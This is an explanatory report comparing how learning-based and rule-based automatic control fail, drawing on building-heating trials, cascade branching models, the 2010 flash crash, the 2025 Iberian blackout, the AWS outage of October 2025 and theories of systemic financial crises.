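# Whether learning-based control fails in different ways from rule-based automation

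## What the two kinds of control are, and what would count as a new kind of failure

Automatic control uses devices to measure the condition of a machine or network and act on it, without a person deciding each step. Power grids, stock exchanges, data centres and cars all depend on it. For most of its history, people wrote the rules these devices followed, such as opening a breaker if the current on a line exceeds a set value. More recently, engineers have given some of this work to controllers that learn their behaviour from data. Rule-based systems have sometimes turned a small fault into a very large one. People disagree about whether trained controllers will fail in the same ways, only more or less often, or in ways that existing defences do not cover.

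### Rules and learned controllers

Building heating shows the difference between the two kinds of control on a small scale. In rule-based automation, people write down the response to each condition in advance. *SINERGYM* (2024), which describes a software testbed for building control, includes a simple rule that moves the thermostat's target by one degree when the average indoor temperature leaves the comfort range. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) gives a longer one. While people are at home, the controller raises the heating target if a room falls more than half a degree below the comfort band, and lowers the cooling target if a room rises more than half a degree above it. When the house is empty, it sets the targets to 18°C for heating and 27°C for cooling. Anyone who reads these rules can work out how the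 controller will respond on any given day, even in conditions that have never occurred, though the response may not be sensible.

A learning-based controller gets its behaviour from fitting to data or to a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for an occupied house in Madrid. It was trained by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a controller by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. The reward penalised the heat pump's electricity use and the number of degrees by which rooms strayed outside the comfort band. Nobody wrote down when to open which valve. The controller, a neural network, trained on a simulated copy of the house for 200 simulated heating seasons. Its inputs are temperatures, humidity, sunlight, wind and the time of day and year, and every half hour it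 sets a temperature for the heating water and a position for each valve. All the numbers in the network can be inspected, but a person can't read a policy from them, and the researchers had to run a separate analysis to find which measurements affected the outputs most.

The two kinds of control differ in whether the link between measurement and action was written or learned. Their inputs can be the same. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, the written rule receives the same measurements as the learned controllers and works within the same limits. By this definition, an LLM agent (a large language model that can use tools and take actions, such as placing orders) is also learning-based control.

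Some learned controllers are frozen before they are installed, meaning they stop learning. The Madrid team installed one of these, and it ran the house from 24 March to 5 April 2026 with no further training. The trial is evidence that a frozen controller can run a house, but it is little evidence that one does so better than a rule-based controller, because it covered less than two weeks of mild weather and had no rule-based controller for comparison.

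Other learning-based controllers keep changing while in use. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran a controller for a month in an occupied house in Indiana and let it revise its own parameters every night. One parameter represented the area through which sunlight warms the house. It started near zero and became negative, which meant that, in the controller's model, sunlight cooled the house. The controller still saved about 21% of the heat pump's energy, with a wide margin of error (2.6 to 38.3%), partly by keeping the house colder, and the occupants complained of discomfort three times. Because this kind of fault develops after installation, a test on installation day cannot find it.

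Freezing a controller also has a drawback. *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for Control of Smart Buildings* (2020) compared a frozen controller with one that kept retraining. The frozen controller had last trained in warm weather and tended to keep the building cool. When the weather turned cold, it supplied too little heat, so the building's other heating units started up and used more energy. Over 31 weeks, the frozen controller still saved 12.8% of cooling energy and the retrained one 12.6%, but these figures leave out heating.

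The underlying problem is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a controller was trained on and those it meets in use. In Madrid, steam from the shower spread through open bathroom doors and caused jumps in humidity that had never occurred in the simulated house. Humidity was among the measurements that most influenced the controller. Manjavacas and colleagues report that control stayed coherent, but they extended the simulation to include the steam. Performance has dropped further in other cases. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a research agenda from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, describes racing drones trained by reinforcement learning that beat the Swiss champion by half a second but lost easily to human champions after a small change to the course.

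Few real systems use only one kind of control. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes building control as a stack of layers. The PID controller, near the bottom, is a fixed formula that sets the output from the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Reinforcement learning can replace that formula, adjust its settings, or choose the targets it tracks from a layer above. It can also work jointly with a controller that plans ahead using a model of the building. The Indiana house had a layered system in which the learned part only set the thermostat's target, and the manufacturer's control ran the compressor and fans.

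The connection between the layers caused problems there. The learned controller planned in units of electric power, but the thermostat accepted only temperatures in half-degree steps, and the power the heat pump then drew sometimes differed considerably from the plan. Mulayim and colleagues think this noise in the data may be one reason the parameters drifted. Their comparison controller also shows that the two kinds of control overlap. Engineers wrote its equations and its objective, while its physical constants and a separate forecast of heat from the sun and other sources came from a month of measurements.

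### How one failure becomes many

Systemic failure needs a cascade, in which each part that fails raises the chance that others fail. A cold bedroom in Indiana doesn't affect the house next door, so it isn't a systemic failure. In a power grid, failures usually spread through load. When one line drops out, its current moves to other lines and brings them nearer to their limits. "Failure" here usually means that protective devices have switched equipment off, which affects the rest of the network in much the same way as breakage. Transmission equipment very rarely breaks, as Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004) point out in *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure*.

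How far this goes depends on two properties of the system, margin and coupling. Margin is the distance between normal operation and the limit at which the system fails. Coupling is tight when one part's failure reaches others quickly, with little slack to absorb it. Underfloor heating is loosely coupled because the floor responds so slowly that the Madrid team gained little by acting more often than twice an hour. A grid is much more tightly coupled. *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation* (Ren and Dobson, 2008) sorts outage records on the assumption that automatic equipment finishes acting within a minute and that human operators usually need up to an hour. Several rounds of automatic switching can therefore happen before an operator responds to the first.

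Dobson and colleagues reduce the process to one number. Suppose that each failure leads on average to λ further failures, each of those to λ more, and so on. A single trigger then produces, on average,

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

failures in all, provided that λ is below 1. At λ = 0.5 the total is 2. At 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.95 it is 20.

Ren and Dobson examined nine years of outages on a regional grid of about 200 lines and grouped them into 226 cascades. Of the 396 outages, 296 were initial and 100 followed from earlier ones, so the average outage had 100/396, or about 0.25, successors (λ). In total, there were only 1.3 outages per initial outage. The value of λ is an average over both calm and strained periods, and it leaves out episodes with some 260 outages in two days because their records lacked exact times. λ describes statistically how outages cluster, and Ren and Dobson do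 not claim that each "parent" outage caused its "children".

In a network with ten triggers a year and λ at 0.9, the expected number of failures is 100 a year. Doubling the triggers would raise it to 200, and so would raising λ to 0.95. Both are changes of rate, because they produce more failures of the familiar kinds. The effect of raising λ depends heavily on its starting value. The same step of 0.05, from 0.25 to 0.30, raises the total per trigger only from 1.33 to 1.43. A controller that slightly reduces margin can therefore double the failures in a network where λ is already high, but adds few where λ is low.

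The formula breaks down at λ = 1, where the system's behaviour changes. Below 1, every cascade dies out. At 1, the probability of a cascade of size r falls only as r to the power −3/2, so a cascade ten times as large is about 32 times as rare. Dobson and colleagues show that if cost grows in proportion to size, large cascades then carry a heavy share of the total risk despite their rarity. Above 1, some cascades still die out, while others continue until nothing is left to fail. If λ is 1.1 and successors follow the Poisson distribution that Dobson and colleagues use, about 18% of single triggers would start one of these total failures. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) describes the resulting pattern as two-peaked, with many small events, a cluster of enormous ones and few in between.

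Dobson and colleagues argue that λ rises smoothly with load, from below 1 in a network that carries almost nothing to above 1 in a network with every component at its limit, so it must equal 1 at some load in between. An operator who adds load gradually can cross that point with the same equipment, software and sorts of fault as before. The outcome is then qualitatively different, even though only the load has changed. A collapse of unprecedented size is therefore poor evidence, on its own, for a new kind of failure.

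A single λ can also understate how close a network is to its critical point. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) tracks three things in simulated blackouts: lines that drop out, customers who lose supply, and network nodes that become isolated. It replaces λ with the largest eigenvalue of a table showing how many events of each type follow, on average, from one event of each type. The simulated grid was closer to the critical point when the table included the links between types, so counting line outages alone would have made the grid look safer than it was.

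### Telling a change of kind from a change of rate

A change of rate means that known failures become more or less frequent, fast or large. A change of kind requires a failure that has a new origin, spreads by a new route, or gets past safeguards that stopped earlier failures. In the branching table, a new route is an entry that used to be zero.

A new origin also adds triggers, and a new route or a defeated safeguard also raises λ, so counts of failures cannot settle whether a kind of failure is new. One has to look at the mechanism, and even then the answer depends largely on how finely one describes it. The Madrid steam looks like a new origin, since a thermostat that reads only temperature cannot respond to humidity. But written rules also meet unforeseen conditions. Dobson and colleagues mention grids that run under conditions nobody could have anticipated when choosing the settings,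 which is essentially distribution shift.

A failure of learning-based control should count as a new kind if the safeguards that contained failures of rule-based control do not contain it. If they do, the failures are of the same kind for practical purposes, however different they look inside the controller. For example, a fixed cap on the temperature of the heating water limits the damage from both a badly written rule and a neural network's error.

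The answer affects what engineers should build. If only the rate of failure changes, they need more of what they already have, which means fewer triggers, more reserve and lower loading. Dobson and colleagues propose, for example, choosing a ceiling for λ safely below 1 and running the network under it. They add that this has an economic cost, because a network with that much margin carries less than it could. Whether learned optimisers will increase the pressure to give up that margin is disputed. If the kind of failure changes, engineers need different defences, and more of the old ones may achieve little. Wider margins on every power line do not help if the failure spreads through software that all the operators share. Conversely, a grid operator who pays for exotic monitoring of a neural network wastes money if the real problem is that λ has risen to 0.95.

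There are three competing views. The first is that learning only makes known failures faster and larger, because accidents arise, as the sociologist Charles Perrow argued, from complexity and tight coupling in the system as a whole. The second is that learning adds failures that fixed rules cannot have. The National Academies lean toward this view when they write of risks "previously non-existent or minimal" in traditional systems, though "or minimal" would fit a change in how often known failures occur just as well. The third is that learned control can make systems more stable than written rules do, by adapting to conditions for which the rules have no good response.

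## How rule-based automation has cascaded

All three views compare learned controllers with written rules, so judging them requires knowing how systems run by written rules have collapsed. Three collapses have detailed official accounts: a crash in US share prices in 2010, a blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, and an outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025. They show well how rule-based automation fails, but they are a poor guide to how often it does, because they are well known for being large.

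### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast. At one point the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down 1,010 points on the day, or about 9%, according to *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) by CME Group, which runs the futures exchange where the fall began. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official inquiry report by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and for shares. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of its summary.

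The fall started in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and was then worth about $50,000. Traders were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. In a market, margin consists largely of standing offers to buy, because they absorb sales before the price falls far. By 2:30 pm, standing offers to buy E-minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion, so more than half the margin had gone before the cascade began.

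At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program whose only rule was to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took price, time and volume into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

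A rule like this works if heavy trading means many people want to buy. On 6 May much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very often but hold little for long. They were probably among the first buyers of the selling program's contracts, and they built up a net holding of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 pm they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce that holding, while trading nearly 140,000 in total, a third of the market's volume. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. The E-mini's price fell about 3% in four minutes.

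A simplified model shows how the rule could feed on itself. Suppose that each contract the program sells leads to *m* contracts of trading, counting the sale itself and every resale, and that all other trading amounts to *B* contracts a minute. The program's next minute of selling is then

S(next) = 0.09 × (B + m × S(now)).

The product 0.09 × *m* plays the same role here as λ does in a power grid. If *m* is 5, selling settles at 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8 times the level it would reach without the feedback. If *m* is above about 11, selling grows without limit. In the real market *m* was not constant, and it probably rose sharply once the fast traders began trading among themselves.

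That happened at about 2:45 pm. Few other buyers were left, and the fast traders bought and resold the same contracts to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7%, and standing offers to buy shrank to $58 million, less than 1% of their level that morning. Arbitrage firms were buying the cheap E-minis and selling shares and index funds against them, which spread the fall to the stock market.

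*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the fast traders' programs had malfunctioned, using records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, covering over 15,000 accounts. It estimated how the holdings of the 16 most active intermediaries changed from second to second as the price moved, and found no significant change in this relation while the price was falling. The group never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, so it could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The unchanged relation suggests that these programs made the crash worse by carrying on as usual, although the fall lasted only about 800 seconds and the test might have missed a modest change in behaviour. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that the fast traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. The records identify accounts and trades rather than software,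 so they don't show whether all 16 followed written rules. The program that sold the 75,000 contracts certainly did, and it worked as its users had instructed.

Another written rule ended the fall. The exchange's matching system halts trading when pending orders would push the price beyond a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points in either direction. The halt came at 2:45:28 pm and lasted five seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that traders could place, change or cancel orders during the halt, but no trade could go through, and an auction then set the price at which trading resumed. Buyers returned and the price began to rise. The selling program, which had sold about 35,000 contracts during the fall, sold the remaining 40,000 or so as the market recovered, finishing at about 2:51 pm. The selling program's rule therefore caused a crash only because the market also had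 few buyers and a group of traders whose reselling inflated the volume.

In individual shares, pauses made matters worse. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved past a threshold, so that staff could check the data and the firm's risks. This was sensible for each firm, but so many stopped or cut back together that some shares had almost no buyers. Orders to sell at any price were then filled at a penny, against placeholder quotes that firms post only to satisfy a duty to quote at all times. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The firms' separate pauses had removed buyers while the market stayed open, whereas the exchange's pause had stopped everyone at once, so nobody had to trade while buyers were missing. By about 3 pm, most of these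 firms had checked their systems and resumed trading, and most prices had recovered.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electrical power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, and its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives the sequence of events to the second. The blackout was Europe's most severe in more than 20 years and the first in which the cascade spread through excessive voltage.

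Grid voltage depends heavily on reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating current that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Lightly loaded transmission lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it, which lowers the voltage. When the voltage gets too high, protective devices disconnect equipment to prevent damage. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. Spain's limit left little margin before generators began to disconnect.

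The voltage started to vary noticeably at about 10:30. The grid later had episodes of oscillation, in which power swings back and forth between distant regions. The Spanish and French operators damped the swings using an agreed procedure. The procedure also reduced the load on transmission lines, which raised the voltage, though the voltage stayed within the permitted range. During the oscillations the voltage had at times been low, so operators had disconnected some of the shunt reactors, which lower voltage. Staff in Spain switch these reactors by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

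Many wind and solar plants could not help either, because they ran at a fixed power factor. Under this rule, a plant absorbs reactive power in constant proportion to the active power it produces, whatever the voltage. A plant that absorbs 10 units while producing 100 will absorb only 6 when its output drops to 60. If output falls while the voltage is high, the plant absorbs less when it should absorb more. Some plants could change output so quickly that the effect on voltage was as abrupt as switching equipment on or off. Spain also relied on conventional power stations to hold the voltage down. They had to follow a reference level for at least 75% of the time, but some fell short, which had no economic consequence. The requirement also did not specify how they should respond to rapid changes.

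The second rule was overvoltage protection, which disconnects a generator once the voltage at its connection passes a set level. A disconnected generator no longer absorbs reactive power, so the voltage rises for the generators that remain, and more of them reach their own limits. ENTSO-E gives these times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
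| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

The three large losses totaled about 2,000 MW in 20 seconds. Small generators, including household solar panels, were also disconnecting, so local networks drew more power from the transmission grid. In some parts of the grid, the changed flows left lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage again.

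Both countries had an automatic defence, load shedding, which cuts off blocks of customers to bring demand back into line with supply. It operated as planned but could not stop the collapse. Rising voltage was driving the cascade, and cutting off customers tends to raise voltage further because it reduces the load on power lines. The cascade ended only when Spain and Portugal had lost all their load, 25,638 MW and 5,900 MW respectively, according to the trade site Digital Substation. With the lines to France disconnected, the rest of Europe's grid saw no significant disturbance. Operators restored the Portuguese transmission grid at 00:22 the next morning and the Spanish one at 04:00, according to another trade site, Power Peak Digest.

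The fixed power factor control did what it was written to do. The protective devices also acted on their settings, but ENTSO-E found that many of those settings differed from the applicable requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. The panel names no single cause. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a web page that accompanies the report, lists oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid cuts in output and disconnections among the many factors that interacted. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the UK Energy Research Centre, rejects claims by some commentators that the blackout was caused by too much renewable energy or by too little inertia, the stored motion of heavy turbines that slows changes in frequency. The panel's findings support its conclusion about renewable energy, because the problem with the wind and solar plants was how they were controlled, and the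 panel considers the remedies already technically feasible.

The blackout spread by a route that no earlier blackout in the region had taken, and it got past a safeguard that both countries relied on. If a new kind of failure is one that existing defences do not contain, this blackout was one. Yet the causes the panel identified were fixed settings, manual switching and a thin margin, none of which involves learning. Written rules can therefore produce new kinds of failure when the system around them changes. Anyone who attributes a new kind of failure to learned control has to show that the mechanism depends on learning, not just that the failure is new.

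### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing and storage to other companies. Its Northern Virginia region began to fail at 11:48 pm Pacific Time on 19 October 2025, and the last services recovered at about 2:20 pm the next day, apart from some backlogs. heise online's *AWS Outage* reported that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. The fullest account, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, comes from AWS itself, whereas regulators and an outside panel investigated the other two cases.

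The failure began with the addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Computers find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name into a list of numerical addresses. Because the addresses change constantly, AWS had automated the list. A program called the Planner regularly produced new plans of which addresses to use, and three copies of a program called the Enactor, in separate locations, put the plans into effect. AWS used three so that the work would continue if one failed. Two of them then interfered with each other:

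1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, which was true at the time. It then met unusual delays and worked slowly through the list of addresses to update.
2. The Planner went on producing newer plans.
3. The second Enactor picked up one of the newest plans, applied it everywhere and began deleting plans that were much older.
4. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address record and replaced the new plan with its old one. It did not repeat the check it had made at the start.
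5. The second Enactor's clean-up found that this plan was many generations old and deleted it, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

Each program followed its code, but the designers had not foreseen a race condition, a defect that causes an error only when events happen in a particular order. The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying further plans, so the automation could not repair the error. Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes. Some of their internal tools also depended on DynamoDB, and they had to get those working before they could restore the records by hand at 2:25 am.

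Repairing the database did not end the outage. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, keeps track of its physical servers through temporary leases. A management program renews each lease every few minutes with a check that needs DynamoDB. While the database was unreachable, leases slowly expired. Virtual machines that were already running continued to work, but customers could not start new ones. At 2:25 am the management program tried to restore leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failed attempt added another to the queue, so the program made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 am engineers began to limit incoming work and restart parts of the management system, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 am.

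The recovery then set off another failure. The system that gives new virtual machines their network settings had a backlog, so some machines came into service before they were reachable. A separate program checks the health of the load balancers, which spread customers' traffic across machines, and takes unhealthy ones out of service. It removed machines it could not reach, then put them back when they passed the next check. The constant switching overloaded the program and delayed its checks. The delays triggered an automatic rule that takes a whole location out of service, so customers lost working capacity. At 9:36 am engineers switched the rule off, the healthy capacity came back and the connection errors stopped.

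Similar interactions occurred in other services. Redshift, a data-analysis service, automatically replaces machines whose login credentials have expired, but no new machines were available, so the replacements stalled and left customers' databases unavailable. AWS's support site had moved to another region as designed. It was also built to ignore an account-checking system if that system failed to respond, but the system returned wrong answers instead, and the site shut out legitimate customers.

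DynamoDB's addresses were missing for a little over two and a half hours, and the services that depended on it took almost twelve more hours to recover. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the defect. It is also adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed health checks.

### What the three cascades have in common

In each of the three systems, a controller protected one part by withdrawing it, and the remaining parts had to carry more of the load. Trading firms stopped buying, generators disconnected, and health checks removed machines. Each action made sense given what the controller could measure, but it also worsened the measurements that other controllers relied on, so they withdrew their parts too. A trading firm's threshold or a generator's voltage setting works well when only one unit is in trouble, but does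 harm when all of them are under the same strain, because the withdrawals add up.

The claim that every part behaved correctly is only partly true. The selling program in 2010 carried out its instructions, but the instructions were unwise. In Spain, protective devices worked as set, but many of the settings were wrong for the grid. At AWS, the code had a bug, and it deleted the only working list of addresses. The health checks are a better example of a correct local action that did harm. The cases support a narrower claim, that checking each rule separately would not have been enough. At AWS, for example, a test of one Enactor running alone would have passed.

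All three cascades also spread through something that many parts shared. Traders shared the E-mini's price and volume, generators shared the grid's voltage, and AWS's services shared one database. Adding more units does not remove this kind of dependence. AWS ran three Enactors for reliability, and the fault arose because there was more than one. Spain had many separate solar and wind plants, but many used the same fixed mode and so could not respond to the voltage.

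Speed mattered more in some of these failures than in others. Tight coupling can make a failure too fast for human operators to stop. About 24 seconds passed between the first large loss of generation in Spain and the separation from France, and the final plunge in the E-mini took about 15. Nobody could have diagnosed either in that time. At AWS, only the first error was too fast for people. The leases expired over more than two hours while engineers worked on the problem. Their work was slow because so many systems depended on one another and no one had planned for that combination of failures. A system that complex can keep operators busy for half a day even when it fails slowly.

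The rules causing the damage did not correct themselves in any of the three cases. The exchange halted all trading in the E-mini, the disconnected lines at the French border confined the blackout to the peninsula, and AWS's engineers switched off or restricted the automation.

### The outages of November 2026

Over five days in November 2026, failures disrupted Microsoft's office software, air traffic in the United States and payments at the bank JPMorgan Chase. STL.News' *Three Major Outages* (2026) reported on 16 November that public evidence showed no common cause or coordinated attack.

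Microsoft's email, its Teams chat and meeting service, and other office services failed on 12 November and remained disrupted for almost 24 hours. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) cites reports of trouble from users in 74 countries and territories. UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* summarises Microsoft's preliminary explanation as a combination of a software bug dating from July, extra load from rerouted Teams traffic, and a temporary shortage of servers. The servers that pass requests to Microsoft's services became overloaded and gradually stopped responding, until more than 80% of those in the affected gateway were unavailable. CityNews attributes the extra traffic to a failover, an automatic transfer of work away from a failing part. If that is right, a protective rule again added load to a system with little spare capacity.

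The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide on 13 November. PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment* reports that the trouble followed the replacement of a router. The FAA blamed a flood of data from two sites, according to NDTV Profit's *Six Days, Four Major Outages*. Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks* reports that the failure reached 17 of the country's 22 major control centres. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and all landed safely. The FAA counted 12,462 cancelled flights, not all caused by the stop, and the tracking service FlightAware counted about 9,200. As in the AWS outage, a local fault spread to systems that shared a resource, here communications rather than a database.

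JPMorgan Chase had a smaller problem on 16 November. It said a software bug in one of its own hardware systems had slowed online banking and transfers. Customers of other banks noticed only when they dealt with Chase, so the failure affected people who depended on Chase but did not cascade through the banking system.

Before the outages, social media posts had predicted a worldwide cyberattack for 17 November, and many people connected the two. Apple's services failed that day, which Apple attributed to an internal update. Microsoft said it had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of AI involvement. The FAA and JPMorgan Chase described faults in network equipment and software, and neither explanation involves an AI agent. These are early accounts from the organisations whose systems failed, and Microsoft has promised a fuller report. So far, there is no evidence that AI agents caused any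 of the outages. NDTV Profit attributes them to routine changes in complex systems. Large organisations make such changes all the time, so several failures in one week are weak evidence of a common cause.

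## The view that learning only makes known failures faster and larger

If large accidents come from the structure of a system, replacing its controllers changes little about what can go wrong. Perrow made this case in *Normal Accidents* (1984), drawing on nuclear plants, chemical works and ships. Two economists have since made a related argument about AI and financial crises. Their argument is mathematical, so readers can check how much of the danger comes from learning.

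### Accidents that belong to the system

Perrow's argument rests on two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in unplanned sequences that operators cannot see or quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if it has little slack, its steps must follow a fixed order, and nobody can improvise buffers. Perrow argues that when a system has both properties, small failures will eventually combine into a large one, which he calls a normal accident. By "normal" he means inherent in the system, though such accidents may be rare. *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a blog's collection of extracts from his book, quotes him describing interactive complexity as "a characteristic of a system, not a part or an operator".

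In one of his cases, the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi that some charts showed in the wrong place. The gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped in, grew thinner in the heat, leaked around a shaft into the engine room and evaporated into an explosive gas, which ignited. The crew sprayed water on the fire, which spread the oil. Later a trained fire team opened a door, met a series of explosions and retreated, believing that the oil was still producing gas. The explosions were actually three small, nearly empty gas tanks behind the door bursting in the heat. Automatic control played no part in the accident, and nobody could have predicted it from a list of faulty components.

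Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, applied the theory to automated markets, drawing on 189 interviews with market participants, and found both properties. Trading programs monitor the same list of orders and respond to changes within millionths of a second or less, so one program's output is another's input and people have no time to step in. Most of the programs still followed instructions that people had written, yet their interactions were often impossible to predict. This strongly supports the first view, because the market as a whole was already hard to understand even when people could read the rules behind it. Written code can also fail very fast. In August 2012, dormant code at the trading firm Knight Capital started running and sent millions of mistaken orders, which cost the firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

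Min and Borch also studied Tyler Capital, a London firm that since 2014 has traded only on strategies produced by a machine-learning system. It connects to the same exchanges as its rule-based competitors, and Min and Borch think it faces similar risks.

Perrow's argument shows that a complex and tightly coupled system can collapse whatever controls it, but it leaves open whether some controllers add failures of their own. Perrow also thought that a system's complexity and coupling could change. In his account, better organisation and technical fixes made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled. A learned controller could make a system more so. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) predicts that a larger role for AI components will make a system harder to comprehend and so lead to more normal accidents. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports a similar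 argument by the researcher Matthijs Maas, who also cites the speed of interaction and the race among developers. Both arguments predict more accidents of a kind Perrow had already described, so they fit the first view. The publisher's summary of Perrow's book fits it less well, because it mentions that extra safeguards may create new categories of accident, as at Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped to produce the meltdown. By the same reasoning, a neural network could also create new categories of accident.

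Researchers from a rival school, who study aircraft carriers, firefighters and other organisations with long safety records, deny that such accidents are inevitable. They argue that good organisations catch small incidents and learn from them before they grow. If they are right, the type of controller matters more than Perrow's theory suggests, because staff can learn from a controller's small errors only if they understand them.

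The theory also gives no rates, so it can support the claim that the controller is secondary but not the claim that learning makes failures faster or larger. It does not cover every collapse either. Min and Borch note that Perrow himself denied that the 2008 financial crisis was a normal accident and blamed it on wrongdoing by financiers.

### Old causes of financial crises

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) traces almost every financial crisis since 1763 to the same three weaknesses. First, banks borrow heavily, so a small loss can ruin them. A bank that has funded 95% of its assets with debt fails if those assets lose more than 5% of their value. Second, in a panic, institutions put survival first and rush into cash and other liquid assets. Third, the financial system is opaque, so under stress nobody knows which trading partners are sound. Danielsson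 and Uthemann write that AI "will not create new fundamental causes of crises but will amplify the existing ...".

The amplification comes from how institutions choose between profit and survival. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that a bank pursues profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the remaining one. If an AI system classifies a shock as minor, it will hold its assets or buy more, which steadies prices. If it classifies the shock as a bankruptcy threat, it will sell everything it can at once, because the first seller gets the best price. They therefore expect AI to make ordinary days calmer and crises worse, and to compress events that once took days or weeks into minutes or hours.

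This is a forecast, since Danielsson and Uthemann say that AI has not yet caused a notable crisis and reason from earlier episodes with trading algorithms, including the crash of 19 October 1987. Those episodes fit the view that learning only makes known failures faster and larger, but they cannot show whether learned systems will also fail in ways that the older algorithms did not.

### The run-or-stay game

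A 2025 revision of the paper adds a game in which many institutions each decide whether to run or stay. Running pays 0. Staying always costs *c* but brings a benefit *b* only if there is no crisis, so it pays *b* − *c* without a crisis and −*c* in one. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 4, an institution that stays gains 6 or loses 4. The strength of the system is a number θ between 0 and 1, and a crisis occurs if the share of institutions that run is greater than θ. Each institution sees only a noisy signal of θ and runs if that signal is low enough.

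A crisis occurs when the system's strength is below a threshold θ\*. At the threshold, an institution's signal leaves it undecided between running and staying. It does not know whether the others have seen higher or lower signals, so it treats every share of runners from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance that the share is below θ\* is then θ\* itself, and staying is worth θ\**b* − *c* on average. Setting this to zero gives θ\* = *c*/*b*, or 0.4 with the numbers above. A system with a strength of 0.3 would survive if everyone stayed, but it collapses because each institution fears that too many others will run.

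In Danielsson and Uthemann's account, AI can affect this game through sharper signals, common information and speed. Sharper signals leave the threshold at *c*/*b* but bring the response closer to all-or-nothing. *Ex Machina*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, gives a formula that shows this effect in a closely related model, where investors can withdraw from a fund. Suppose signals of the fund's strength can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction. If the fund's strength is 0.02 below the cutoff, 60% of investors withdraw, and if it is 0.02 above, 40% do. If the maximum error falls to 0.02, the shares become 100% and 0%. Better information thus prevents partial runs on funds just above the cutoff and turns them into full runs on funds just below it, much as Danielsson and Uthemann expect for markets as a whole.

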